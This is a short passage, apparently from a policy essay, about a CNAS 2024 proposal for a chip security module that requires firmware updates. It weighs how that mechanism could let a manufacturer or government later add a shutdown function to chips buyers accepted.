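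Buyers would also want to know who controls future updates. CNAS's 2024 proposal includes a security module that could block a chip from operating until its owner installed the latest firmware. This would let the manufacturer fix weaknesses before many holders had exploited them. It would also let the manufacturer, or a government that could give it orders, add a shutdown function to chips that buyers had accepted because the chips lacked one.
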